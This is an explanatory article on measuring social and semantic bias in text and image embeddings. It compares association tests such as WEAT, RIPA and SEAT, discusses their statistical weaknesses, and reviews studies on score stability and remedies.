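# Detecting hidden biases in embeddings and comparing embedding models

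## What embeddings are and what counts as bias in them

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a computer model uses to represent a word, a text or an image. The model places items with similar meanings near one another, so a program can estimate how similar two items are by measuring the distance between their vectors. Search engines use embeddings to find documents that match a query's meaning even when the wording differs. Other programs use them to group articles by topic, sort messages or match CVs to job advertisements. Because the models learn from text and images that people made, the distances also reflect associations in that material. In a widely used set of word vectors, for instance, "nurse" lies nearer to "she" than to "he". Distances can also depend on features that have little to do with meaning, such as the length of a text. Researchers who audit embeddings try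 to detect such patterns, compare them across models and work out which do harm.

### How a model learns its vectors

The older method relies on which words occur near each other. *Speciesism in everyday language*, a psychology paper that uses word vectors, gives a simple example. A program takes the string "please put the knife on the table", removes "knife", and has a neural network predict the missing word from its neighbours. Training then adjusts the network so that "knife" becomes more probable. Over a large body of text, the vectors for "knife" and "fork" end up close together because the words fill the same gaps, even though nobody tells the program what either word means.

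Two words can have similar vectors even if they don't often appear next to each other. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) point out in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* that the phrase "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", presumably because writers don't mention gender when it is the one readers expect. A simple count of word pairs would therefore suggest that nursing is a male occupation. But the vector for "nurse" is closer to "female" because it reflects all the contexts in which the word appears.

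Newer models learn from matched pairs, such as a question and a passage that answers it. Training pulls the two vectors of a pair together and pushes other texts away. Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues (2026), in *EmbeddingGemma 2*, describe a current Google model that learns partly in this way. Stripped of its refinements, the quantity that training tries to make small is

loss = −log [ e^(s⁺/τ) / ( e^(s⁺/τ) + Σ e^(s⁻/τ) ) ]

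Here s⁺ is the similarity between a query and its match, each s⁻ is the similarity between the query and a text that does not match, and τ is a constant that sets how heavily the loss weights the non-matching texts most similar to the query. The loss falls as s⁺ rises relative to the s⁻ values. The formula does not measure meaning, so if the matching passages in the training data happen to be shorter than the others, or more often about men, vectors that encode those traits will lower the loss too. EmbeddingGemma 2 also spends much of its training copying the vectors of a larger Google model, which could plausibly pass on that model's associations.

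*Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025) sorts text embeddings into four generations. The first, which includes word2vec and GloVe, consists of static word vectors, meaning that each word has the same vector in every sentence. This is a problem for words with several senses, because one vector has to represent them all. When Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues compared word vectors with census data on ethnic groups in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017), they left "conductor" out of the regressions because it can refer to someone who works on a train or someone who leads an orchestra.

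A contextual model such as BERT computes a new vector for each occurrence of a word from the words around it, whereas a static embedding gives each word one fixed vector. *One Word Is Not Enough* (2025) cites a 2019 result by Ethayarajh that static embeddings explain less than 5% of the variance in BERT's contextual vectors. An auditor who finds a bias in a static embedding cannot assume that BERT has the same bias, and has to choose sentences in which to look for it.

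The later generations (sentence encoders and embeddings from large language models) can represent a whole text as one vector. EmbeddingGemma 2 splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a contextual vector for each, averages them, converts the average to 768 numbers and scales the result to length 1. The average includes every token, even a name or pronoun irrelevant to the text's subject.

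Joint image-text embeddings place pictures and text in the same vector space. CLIP, an early and influential example, does this with separate text and image models, so a program can measure how well a caption fits a photograph. EmbeddingGemma 2 instead passes text, images, audio and video through one shared network. With either design, a program can also measure how close a photograph of a person is to the word "doctor".

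### Similarity and ranking

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator is the dot product, which is found by multiplying the vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up the results. The denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths. A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

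A dense retriever is a search system that ranks documents by this kind of similarity score. It embeds the documents in advance and stores the vectors. When a query arrives, it embeds that too, computes the similarities and returns the most similar documents. Suppose the query "how to become CEO" has the vector (3, 4), whose length is 5. The two coordinates are invented and stand in for the several hundred in a real embedding.

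| Document | Vector | Length | Dot product with query | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career profile of a chief executive | (4, 3) | 5 | 24 | 0.96 |
| History of a company | (12, 5) | 13 | 56 | 0.86 |
| Bread recipe | (4, −3) | 5 | 0 | 0.00 |

For the profile, the dot product is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24, and dividing it by the product of the vectors' lengths, 5×5, gives a cosine of 0.96. The profile ranks first by cosine, but the company history would rank first by raw dot product, only because its vector is longer. Some retrievers use the dot product, including the five analyzed in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff, 2026). The two measures are equal when a model scales every vector to length 1, as EmbeddingGemma 2 does.

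Cosine similarities from different models are not on the same scale, so a difference of 0.05 between two documents' scores may be trivial in one model but decisive in another. Schechter Vera and colleagues note that embeddings often form a narrow cone. Within it, even unrelated texts have a high cosine similarity. The researchers added a training penalty that pushes the embeddings of random pairs towards right angles.

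### Bias, and harm to whom

"Bias" here means social or semantic bias. A representation has a social bias if it treats social groups differently in a way that is unwanted for a stated use. It has a semantic bias if it favors a feature other than the relevant meaning, such as length, position or language. A bias can be both. For example, a retriever that ranks standard English above the same content in African-American English is ranking by form rather than meaning, and the people it disadvantages are mostly Black Americans.

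We tie the definition to a stated use because bias depends on the standard applied. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, define bias as deviation from a standard, such as a statistical, moral or legal one. The same system can meet one standard and violate another, so they conclude that calling a system biased without naming the standard is uninformative.

*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology, 54 of them about embeddings, and criticized them for often failing to explain what is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. The survey sorted the papers by two kinds of harm. Allocational harm occurs when a system distributes jobs, credit or other resources unfairly between groups, such as when a CV search passes over qualified women. Representational harm occurs when a system demeans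 a group, shows it in a worse light than others or fails to acknowledge that it exists. One example, from *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), is a search for "successful leaders" that returns mostly documents about men.

Thirty of the 146 papers gave allocational harm as a motive, but only four had a technique for measuring or reducing it. Papers on embeddings were especially likely to justify a measurement by a hypothetical later effect, typically on CV filtering, that nobody measured. Blodgett and colleagues also want researchers to treat demeaning portrayal as a harm in its own right and to explain why it is harmful.

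Researchers still often leave "bias" undefined, despite criticism of the practice. In *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, Ghosh and Wilson (2025) reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI systems, published before and after that criticism. They found no working definition of the word in 155 of them, more than half of which appeared in the preceding five years. A bias score alone therefore does not establish harm, though the missing definitions don't make the measurements wrong.

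### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Audits of embeddings produce evidence for four different claims.

1. **Association.** Words for one group lie nearer than words for another to some attribute, such as career words. Group membership need not be readable as a result, because an average tendency across lists of words may leave no trace in the vector of one person's text.
2. **Readable group membership.** A probe, which is a small classifier that learns to predict an attribute from embeddings, can tell from the vector of a CV whether a man or a woman wrote it. Scores need not change as a result, because the query's vector may have nothing in the direction that carries gender.
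3. **Score change.** The similarity between a query and a text moves when only a name or group word in the text changes. Nobody need be worse off as a result, because the text may keep its place in the list, or whoever reads the list may decide on other grounds.
4. **Worse treatment.** People in one group get fewer interviews, or meet demeaning results, or cannot find what they need.

The toy retriever can show the gaps. Suppose we add a third coordinate that records gender, so a male chief executive's profile becomes (4, 3, 1) and the same profile of a woman becomes (4, 3, −1). A probe could read gender from the vector without error, yet both versions score 0.94 if the query is (3, 4, 0). If the query leans slightly male, at (3, 4, 1), the man's profile scores 0.96 and the woman's 0.88. The company history, with 0 as its third coordinate, scores 0.84, so either version would still come first.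 If the history scored 0.90 instead, the woman's profile would drop to second place.

### When is an accurate association a bias?

In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) used WEAT, an association test for word vectors, and found that "flower" lies closer to pleasant words than "insect" does. They call this association morally neutral. It is not a social bias, because it involves no social group, but it could still be a semantic bias if it interfered with the meaning relevant to a task. For example, a museum might use these vectors to sort visitors' comments, and the program might mark "we saw the insect room" as a complaint because the vectors link insects with unpleasantness.

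"Nurse" is harder to judge, because most nurses are women and the vector may reflect that. Garg and colleagues compared the gender association of occupation words in vectors trained on Google News text with women's share of each occupation in the United States in 2015. The share accounted for 46% of the variation in gender association, and words for occupations near an even split showed no measurable lean toward either gender. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) found a correlation of 0.57 for 62 British occupations, which corresponds to about a third of the variation.

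So the vectors track the labour market loosely and opinion more closely. Garg and colleagues also had online workers rate how stereotypically male or female each occupation seemed. When they put these ratings and the actual gender shares into one regression, the ratings still predicted the vectors, but the shares were no longer a significant predictor. The raters may not represent the American public, and the effects of two overlapping predictors are hard to separate. Still, it is too generous to say that the vectors merely reflect the facts.

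Researchers disagree about what should follow if embeddings do reflect the facts exactly. In Princeton CITP's *Language necessarily contains human biases*, a blog post about a draft of the Caliskan paper, Narayanan sorts biases into prejudices, facts about the world and innocuous associations. He argues that algorithms have no good way of telling these apart, and that engineers should leave the representation alone and change how a system acts on it. "Bias is meaning", he writes. Hal Daumé III, later a co-author of the Blodgett survey, replied under the post that he found it hard to see gender as part of the definition of "doctor" or "nurse". Bryson answered that a term's meaning is the set of expectations people have about its use. Bolukbasi and colleagues would instead change the representation. They accept that "brother" should be closer to "man", since the word is male by definition,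 but want "nurse" to be equally distant from "he" and "she". They advise erring on the side of neutrality even where the association might be statistically useful.

Whether an association between gender and occupation counts as bias depends more on the stated use of the embedding than on a theory of meaning. A historian studying how Americans wrote about work in 1950 needs that association as data, and removing it would ruin the study. In a search over job candidates, it is a social bias even when accurate, because women's share of an occupation is a fact about the occupation and not about the applicant. Ranking can also exaggerate a small association. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine a search for computer science students at a university whose 127 student pages differ only in the names. If the embedding links male names slightly more closely to computing terms, John's page would rank above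 Mary's, and the men could end up at the top of the list. Danks and London consider a case where gender may correlate with a trait that is legitimately relevant to the job but hard to measure, and they give no fixed answer on whether a system may then use gender as a stand-in.

A search for "ovarian cancer" should favour documents about women, as Chen and colleagues say, whereas for "how to become CEO", swapping male, female or neutral wording in an otherwise identical document should not change its ranking. Yang and colleagues offer equal average scores for both groups as one possible definition of fairness for language models. An auditor who applied that definition to retrieval would wrongly count the cancer search as biased. But the searcher needs material about the disease, so a treatment guide that says "patients" throughout is as relevant as one that says "women". A retriever that ranked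 the neutral guide lower would have a semantic bias even on this query.

Removing the unwanted effect while keeping the wanted one may be difficult. In the retrievers that Chen and colleagues examined, a small set of attention heads (the components that pass information between tokens) carried both the gender signal and the signal that a document's words match the query's. Adjusting those heads to even out the results for "how to become CEO" could also change how well the system matches documents to queries in general.

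## Association tests and how stable their scores are

The most widely used test for associations in word vectors is adapted from a psychology test, the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Anthony Greenwald and two colleagues published in 1998. The IAT measures how quickly people sort words with two keys. In one round, participants press one key for flowers and pleasant words and the other for insects and unpleasant words. In another round, flowers share a key with unpleasant words. Most people are faster in the first round, which psychologists take as a sign that people link flowers with pleasantness. Psychologists still disagree about how well these differences in speed capture unconscious attitudes, but the published word lists made the test easy to adapt.

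### From reaction times to cosines

Caliskan and colleagues replaced reaction time with cosine similarity. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) needs two lists of target words, X and Y, such as flowers and insects, and two lists of attribute words, A and B, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. The association of a single target word w is

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

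It is positive if w lies closer on average to A than to B. The test statistic compares the two target lists, which have the same number of words:

S = sum of s(x, A, B) over all x in X − sum of s(y, A, B) over all y in Y

The effect size d puts the difference on a scale without units:

d = [ mean of s over X − mean of s over Y ] / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

A permutation test then estimates how easily chance could produce the result. It pools the target words, divides them into two equal groups in every possible way and recomputes S each time. The p-value is the share of divisions in which S is at least as large as in the original grouping.

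Caliskan and colleagues took their word lists from published IAT studies and ran the test on GloVe vectors that other researchers had trained on 840 billion tokens of web text.

| Target words (first vs second) | Attribute words | Words per target list | d in people | d in vectors | p in vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers vs insects | pleasant vs unpleasant | 25 | 1.35 | 1.50 | 10⁻⁷ |
| Instruments vs weapons | pleasant vs unpleasant | 25 | 1.66 | 1.53 | 10⁻⁷ |
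| European American vs African American names | pleasant vs unpleasant | 32 | 1.17 | 1.41 | 10⁻⁸ |
| Male vs female names | career vs family | 8 | 0.72 | 1.81 | 10⁻³ |
| Math vs arts | male vs female terms | 8 | 0.82 | 1.06 | 0.018 |
| Science vs arts | male vs female terms | 8 | 1.47 | 1.24 | 10⁻² |
| Mental vs physical disease | temporary vs permanent | 6 | 1.01 | 1.38 | 10⁻² |
| Young vs old people's names | pleasant vs unpleasant | 8 | 1.42 | 1.21 | 10⁻² |

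Every association pointed the same way in the vectors as in people. When Caliskan and colleagues repeated the tests on word2vec vectors trained on Google News, they again found large and significant effects. The career test has the smallest effect in people but the largest in the vectors. They warn against comparing effect sizes from the two tests, because the "subjects" of WEAT are words and the subjects of the IAT are people.

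Caliskan and colleagues also tested names from a 2004 field experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers nearly 5,000 résumés that were identical except for the names. Applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to be offered an interview than those with African American names. In the vectors, the European American names were closer to pleasant words, with an effect size (d) of 1.50 for one list of pleasant and unpleasant words and 1.28 for another. To link the two findings, Caliskan and colleagues assumed that nearness to pleasant words is a proxy for an invitation to interview. That is a reasonable hypothesis about why employers discriminate, but the employers were not using word vectors, so the result is not evidence that an embedding kept anyone from getting a job.

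### What the effect size leaves out

Suppose each target list has only two words, with associations of 0.10 and 0.06 in one list and −0.02 and −0.06 in the other. The means are 0.08 and −0.04, which differ by 0.12. The sample standard deviation of all four numbers (dividing by n − 1) is 0.073, so d is 0.12 / 0.073 = 1.64. This seems like a huge effect, but there are only six ways to divide four words between the two lists with two in each.

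| First pair | Second pair | S |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.06 (the real division) | −0.02, −0.06 | 0.24 |
| 0.10, −0.02 | 0.06, −0.06 | 0.08 |
| 0.10, −0.06 | 0.06, −0.02 | 0.00 |
| 0.06, −0.02 | 0.10, −0.06 | 0.00 |
| 0.06, −0.06 | 0.10, −0.02 | −0.08 |
| −0.02, −0.06 | 0.10, 0.06 | −0.24 |

Only the real division reaches 0.24, so p is 1/6, far from significant. That is the smallest p-value possible when four words are split into two lists of two. The minimum is 1/70 with four words per list and 1/12,870 with eight. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) also warns that a large effect size does not guarantee high significance.

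Caliskan and colleagues describe p as the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed, but their printed formula counts only divisions whose S is strictly greater than the observed value. A program that follows the formula exactly would report p = 0 for this example, which looks like certainty even though the result is based on only four words.

Dividing all four associations by ten shrinks the difference between the lists to 0.012, but the standard deviation shrinks with it, so d is still 1.64. A difference of 0.012 might never cause a retriever to reorder two documents. Adding 0.20 to all four associations also leaves d unchanged, although every word now lies closer to A than to B. The result for young and old people's names (d = 1.21) therefore does not establish that old people's names lean towards unpleasant words. They may just lean less towards pleasant words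 than young people's names do. An auditor can show how large the difference is and which way each list leans by reporting the average associations next to d, which takes no extra work.

Psychology's conventions for d, where 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, don't apply to WEAT. They are meant for a version of d that normally divides by the variation within each group. WEAT divides by the variation among all the target words, which includes the gap between the groups, so its d can't exceed 2, or slightly less if the standard deviation is calculated with the sample formula. The career result of 1.81 is therefore close to the maximum. It means that the male and female names barely overlap in their associations, but the difference between those associations could still be small.

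### A direction for gender

Where WEAT compares lists of words, Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for a single direction in the vector space that represents gender, so that they could score any word by its position along it. Subtracting the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" gives one candidate, but individual pairs are noisy because words have other meanings. "Man", for example, is also a verb and an exclamation. So they computed the differences for ten pairs, including she–he, woman–man, daughter–son and Mary–John, and used principal component analysis to find the direction that accounts for the most variation among them. This bias direction, g, accounted for the majority of the variation, a much larger share than the top direction would among ten random vectors.

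To measure what they call direct bias, they take a set N of words that ought to be neutral and average the size of each word's cosine with g:

direct bias = average of |cos(w, g)|ᶜ over all w in N

The exponent c sets how strict the measure is. At c = 0 any overlap with g counts fully, and at c = 1 each word counts in proportion to its overlap. With c = 1, the average for 327 occupation words was 0.08. This is modest, since two random directions in a 300-dimensional space have an average absolute cosine of about 0.05, though Bolukbasi and colleagues conclude that many occupation words have a substantial gender component. Positions along the she–he line correlated with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation is (0.51), and word2vec and GloVe vectors put the occupations in much the same order (0.81), which is better evidence that the direction means something.

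The direction g can also be used to look for indirect bias, an association between two neutral words that runs through gender. For example, "receptionist" lies closer to "softball" than to "football". Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the part of each vector that lies along g, rescaled the rest to length 1 and measured how far the similarity fell. The similarity between "receptionist" and "softball" fell by 67%, while that between "pitcher" and "softball" did not fall, as one would hope, since a pitcher is a softball player. Bolukbasi and colleagues also proposed removing g from the vectors of neutral words, but other researchers could still group the altered words by gender.

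### Analogies were weaker evidence than they looked

Many people know about bias in embeddings from a single example, the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker". To complete "a is to b as c is to …", the standard method returns the word d with the highest value of

cos(d, c) − cos(d, a) + cos(d, b)

Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2020), in *Fair Is Better than Sensational*, point out that the usual analogy software will not return any of the three input words. The query "man is to doctor as woman is to …" can therefore return "nurse" or "gynecologist" but not "doctor", the answer one would want from an unbiased model. When they lifted the restriction, the method returned "doctor". It also returned "computer programmer" for the famous query "man is to computer programmer as woman is to …".

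That doesn't show the vectors are unbiased, though. Without the restriction, the formula tends to return one of the input words whatever the query, giving answers like "man is to king as woman is to king". Removing the restriction lowered accuracy from 0.71 to 0.21 on a standard set of analogies with known answers. Neither version is a good test for bias, because the restricted one cannot give the neutral answer and the unrestricted one gives it too readily.

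Bolukbasi and colleagues used a different method for most of their analogies. It searches for pairs of words that are not too far apart and whose difference runs parallel to she–he. The researcher doesn't choose the word to be completed, which removes one source of selection. But a word paired with itself has a difference of zero and therefore a score of zero, so "doctor" and "doctor" can never come out as a pair here either. The results also depend on settings. The researchers searched only the 50,000 most frequent words, which excluded "gynecologist" (number 51,839) and "computer programmer" (number 57,255). Crowd workers judged the 150 analogies the method produced. At least half of the ten raters saw a gender stereotype in 29 of them, which supply most of the examples readers remember, and found 72 appropriate.

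Selection can get much worse than this. Nissim and colleagues tried to reproduce analogies about race and religion that Manzini and colleagues had published in 2019. The first version of that paper reported "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police", but Manzini and colleagues had accidentally entered the query the wrong way round and had found the opposite. A later version reported "warzone" as an answer to "Christian is to familial as Muslim is to …". Nissim and colleagues found that word at position 7,172 on average in the list of candidate answers. They accept that embeddings carry human biases but object to using analogies to detect them. Their objection is justified, because a researcher who may choose the query and then pick from a long list of answers can illustrate almost any prejudice.

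### Word frequency and the case for RIPA

WEAT avoids most of that freedom because it averages over word lists fixed in advance. But Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) argue in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* that WEAT has a different flaw, caused by its use of cosine similarity.

Ethayarajh and colleagues start from the fact that training word2vec or GloVe in effect compresses a large table of how often words occur near one another. They call a word unbiased between "man" and "woman" if its entries for those two words are equal. If the compression is perfect and the geometry meets some conditions, such a word has the same dot product with the vectors for "man" and "woman". But cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of the vectors, and the length of a word's vector depends on how frequent the word is. So the two cosines are equal only if "man"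 and "woman" are equally frequent.

Suppose a neutral word has a vector of length 1 and a dot product of 0.6 with each of two attribute words, whose vectors have lengths 2 and 3. The cosines are 0.6/2 = 0.30 and 0.6/3 = 0.20, so WEAT would record an association of 0.10 where the table of counts has none. The error is small for common gender pairs such as "man" and "woman" because the two words are about equally frequent. The lists of pleasant and unpleasant words used for WEAT's results on race and age may not be equally frequent, so the error there could be larger.

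Ethayarajh and colleagues say that WEAT "systematically" overestimates bias. They prove a slightly weaker claim, that WEAT can report an association where there is none by their definition. Unequal word frequencies could also hide a real association. The proof does not show how far off any published score is.

A second proof shows that if each target list has only one word, d must be 2 or −2 whatever the words are, because the standard deviation is half the difference between the two associations. (This assumes the population formula for the standard deviation; with the sample formula, d is 1.41 or −1.41.) The researchers used this to get contradictory results from WEAT. "Door" was more male than "curtain" when the attributes were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they were "woman" and "man". For "dog" and "cat", they obtained the maximum d from a test statistic of 0.001.

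They report p-values of 0.0 for these results and call them highly significant, but the values are 0.0 only because the strict inequality excludes ties. Two words can be divided in only two ways, so if ties count, as Caliskan and colleagues' wording requires, p is 0.5 and the result for doors is not significant. The example is still a fair warning about choosing attribute words, because longer lists reduce the problem but don't remove it.

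As a replacement, the researchers propose the relational inner product association (RIPA). For a single pair of words x and y, it is

RIPA(w) = w · (x − y) / ‖x − y‖

For several pairs, the first principal component of their differences replaces (x − y)/‖x − y‖, so RIPA is a word's position along Bolukbasi and colleagues' bias direction. The formula does not divide by the separate lengths of x and y. In the invented case, w has the same dot product with both, so RIPA is correctly 0.

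Another advantage of RIPA is that an auditor can compute what the score should be from the training text alone and compare it with the score in the vectors. This is possible because, under the same ideal conditions, RIPA equals a constant times log[p(w|x)/p(w|y)], where p(w|x) is the probability of finding w near x in the text. Ethayarajh and colleagues made this comparison for word2vec vectors trained on Wikipedia. For 200 randomly chosen neutral words, the average strength of the gender association was 0.125 in the text and 0.119 in the vectors, so training had not strengthened it. For 68 words from stereotyped analogies, it rose from 0.253 to 0.450. "Nurse" went from −0.19 to −1.05, where negative numbers mean female. "Doctor" leaned slightly female in both the text (−0.14) and the vectors (−0.06), contrary to what the famous analogies suggest.

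The researchers conclude that word2vec amplifies stereotypes, which they plausibly explain by noting that it also draws together the vectors of words that merely share contexts. But the 68 words came from Bolukbasi and colleagues' analogies, which an embedding had produced. Words chosen because they looked gendered in one embedding will tend to look more gendered in another embedding than in the raw text, so the average amplification is probably smaller than these figures suggest.

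RIPA offers no significance test. Ethayarajh and colleagues regard leaving it out as honest, since the vectors alone do not show how many co-occurrences an association is based on. They also say that swapping one gender pair for another should hardly change the scores. That is true only if the difference vectors of the pairs are nearly parallel, and Bolukbasi and colleagues found that they are not. The theory also does not apply to newer models, which do not compress a table of counts. Models that scale all vectors to length 1 avoid the length problem, although rare words can still have poor vectors.

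### Sentences, contexts and images

WEAT's formulas work on any vectors, so researchers have applied the test beyond English words. *Are We Consistently Biased?* (2019) translated it into other languages and applied it to embedding spaces shared by two languages. Sentence encoders are harder to test because researchers must choose which sentences to embed.

In *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (2019), May, Wang and colleagues put WEAT's words into templates with as little content as possible, such as "This is Katie." and "Jamel is here.", and applied the WEAT formulas to the sentence vectors. They ran this test, the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), on seven encoders. The table gives d for four of them, the first of which averages GloVe word vectors.

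| Test | Input | GloVe average | ELMo | GPT | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers vs insects, pleasant vs unpleasant | words | 1.50 | −0.03 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| | sentences | 1.56 | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| European American vs African American names, pleasant vs unpleasant | words | 1.41 | −0.40 | 0.60 | −0.11 |
| | sentences | 0.52 | −0.38 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Male vs female names, career vs family | words | 1.81 | −0.45 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
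| | sentences | 1.74 | −0.38 | 0.35 | 0.08 |

Newer models' lower bias scores are weak evidence that they are less biased. On single words, ELMo, GPT and BERT also show no significant preference for flowers over insects, though they had surely learned from their training text that people like flowers. A test that misses this association could also miss a racial one. May and colleagues say that the test can detect bias but cannot show that there is none.

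Other results also made the researchers doubt the positive findings. The tests that pair math and arts with gender and science and arts with gender are nearly identical, with lists of the same size. For BERT's sentence vectors, the p-values were 0.00001 for the math test and 0.14 for the science test. For GPT they were 0.89 and 0.0001, so each model showed a significant bias on a different test. Three other tests compare European American and African American names using successively shorter lists. Shorter lists should make it harder to reach significance, yet ELMo's p-values on the sentence versions went from 1 to 0.97 to 0.0001.

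The choice of sentence can even reverse a result. May and colleagues tested whether men's names lie closer than women's to words for competence. For BERT, the effect size d was −0.81 with bare names, 0.39 with the empty templates and 1.17 with the sentence "… is an engineer". Only the last was significant, and only before correction for the number of tests.

One explanation is that the templates carry some meaning of their own. "This is" and "is here" occur in particular kinds of text, and they interact with the word in the gap, so the vectors for one list may not form a coherent group. May and colleagues also suggest that cosine similarity is a poor measure of likeness for these encoders. That seems right for BERT and GPT, whose training did not involve comparing whole sentences. It should apply less to current embedding models such as EmbeddingGemma 2, whose training does adjust the similarity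 of whole texts, though the problem with templates remains.

Templates also inflate significance. In SEAT, the sentence versions of the tests gave more significant results than the word versions, but usually smaller effects. For the GloVe average, the effect for European American and African American names fell from 1.41 to 0.52 but remained significant. A likely reason is that each name appears in several templates. The permutation test counts every sentence as a separate item, as though the researchers had collected several times as many names.

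*Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* still uses templates, but more natural ones, such as "he likes math". It scores associations by the probability that BERT assigns to words in the sentence instead of by cosine similarity. This avoids the doubts about cosines, but it only works for models that predict words, and a retriever's embedding model usually does not.

The Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT) uses real sentences instead of templates. It collects sentences that contain each target and attribute word, picks one sentence per word at random, takes the word's vector in that sentence and computes d. It repeats this thousands of times with different sentences and combines the results with a random-effects model, a method from medicine and psychology for pooling studies whose true effects may differ. This produces an average d and its spread, neither of which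 depends on one arbitrary template. The spread is often more informative, since an average near zero may hide strong associations in both directions. However, the results depend on the source of the sentences. If the sentences come from an internet forum, the test measures associations in the sort of things people write there.

The Image Embedding Association Test (iEAT) uses the same formulas with image vectors in place of word vectors. Several human IATs already use photographs that are suitable for this test. Unlike a name, a photograph also includes a background, lighting, clothes and a facial expression, which all affect the vector. If the women in a set of photographs smile more than the men, the results of a pleasantness test may reflect that difference in smiling. Researchers have since run association tests on 131 models that embed images and text together.

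### How far scores move when the auditor changes something

The studies so far found instability more or less by accident. Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, set out to measure it. They trained word2vec and GloVe on three bodies of text: Wikipedia articles, a Reddit forum about science and one about history. For each combination they trained 32 models that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. (A random seed has nothing to do with seed words.) That makes 192 models. They scored words against 23 gender pairs from earlier studies, using three rules:

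- the difference between a word's cosines with the male and the female word, as in WEAT
- RIPA
- a neighborhood measure, which takes the 100 words nearest to a word and subtracts the share that lean female from the share that lean male

Restarting the training mattered least. Du and colleagues used a reliability coefficient that equals 1 when repeated measurements agree perfectly, with values below 0.5 counting as poor. Most words scored above 0.6 under every scoring rule. For word2vec trained on Wikipedia, about one in 10,000 common words fell below 0.5, compared with ten in 10,000 across the whole vocabulary. Scores for rare words are therefore less reliable, but few are poor. An auditor who downloads trained vectors sees the result of only one training run, which is usually good enough for common words.

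The three scoring rules agreed much less. By the same sort of coefficient, their consistency was low for most words and most gender pairs, even though the correlations between their scores ranged from 0.84 to 0.92. The rules probably put words in a similar order but spread them out differently, which lowers the coefficient more than the correlation. If so, an auditor can rely on any of the rules to find the most gendered words in a list, but the sizes of scores from different rules aren't comparable. The training algorithm alone accounted for 43% of the variation in how well the rules agreed on a word, far more than the word's own properties.

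The choice of seed words has drawn the sharpest criticism. Antoniak and Mimno (2021) examined 178 gender pairs from earlier papers and, as Du and colleagues report, found that the choice of pair can greatly change the measured bias. Du and colleagues found that their own 23 pairs were acceptably consistent. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how well a set of items works as a single scale, was mostly above 0.7.

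These findings conflict less than they seem to, because alpha rises with the number of items. With 23 pairs whose scores vary equally, alpha reaches 0.7 when the average correlation between two pairs is only about 0.09. A large set of pairs can therefore give a stable average even when the individual pairs give very different scores, so it is safer to use many pairs than to rely on a result from one. Singular pairs such as boy–girl were also more stable across restarts than plural pairs such as boys–girls.

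The same goes for the lists on the other side of the test. WEAT's eight math words formed a consistent scale in vectors from the science forum, but in vectors from the history forum their consistency was low and depended heavily on the algorithm and the scoring rule. Perhaps people who discuss history use "addition" and "numbers" mostly in ways that have little to do with mathematics. A list validated on one body of text may not measure the same concept in another.

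Frequency is a particular problem for tests of race, because the names of a minority are rarer in most text. Caliskan and colleagues had to drop some African American names that rarely occurred in their data, and they deleted an equal number of European American names at random to keep the lists the same length. The remaining African American names may still be rarer than the European American ones, and so have less reliable vectors.

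### Remedies, and what each one repairs

Some of these problems have simple solutions. Matching the word lists for frequency, or using RIPA on word2vec and GloVe vectors, deals with the frequency effect that Ethayarajh and colleagues proved. An auditor with enough resources can retrain the embeddings with several random seeds to see which words have unstable scores. Antoniak and Mimno urge publishing every seed word, which lets readers check whether the result holds with different seed words, though it does not make the score more stable.

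Another remedy is to have people vet the words. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked crowd workers for words that are male or female by definition, like "waitress", and for words that are stereotypically so, like "sewing". They then assigned each word to whichever member of a seed pair it was closer to, and checked how often this matched the gender the workers had given it. For the definitional words, the match rate was 92% with she–he but only 75% with Mary–John. This check catches seed words that represent their group badly, but it cannot separate the meaning of gender from the stereotype, because the match rate with she–he was also 89% for the stereotyped words.

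Psychologists have long lists of words that people have rated for pleasantness. An auditor can take attribute words from the two ends of such a list, which leaves little freedom to choose words that give a desired result. The words in the middle can be used to check the test. If a model's associations do not follow the human ratings for ordinary words like "holiday" and "dentist", the test does not measure pleasantness in that model, and its results about names are invalid. This check would have exposed the problem with ELMo and BERT before anyone concluded that they were less biased. However, it validates only the attribute lists, and the ratings reflect the raters' language and culture.

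A version of WEAT for single words helps show which group is more closely associated with which set of attribute words. It divides the association s(w, A, B) by the standard deviation of w's cosines with all the attribute words. This gives each name or occupation its own score, which an auditor can compare with facts from outside the embedding. For 50 occupations, Caliskan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between a word's female association and the percentage of women in that occupation in the United States. For 50 names that both men and women use, the correlation with census figures was 0.84.

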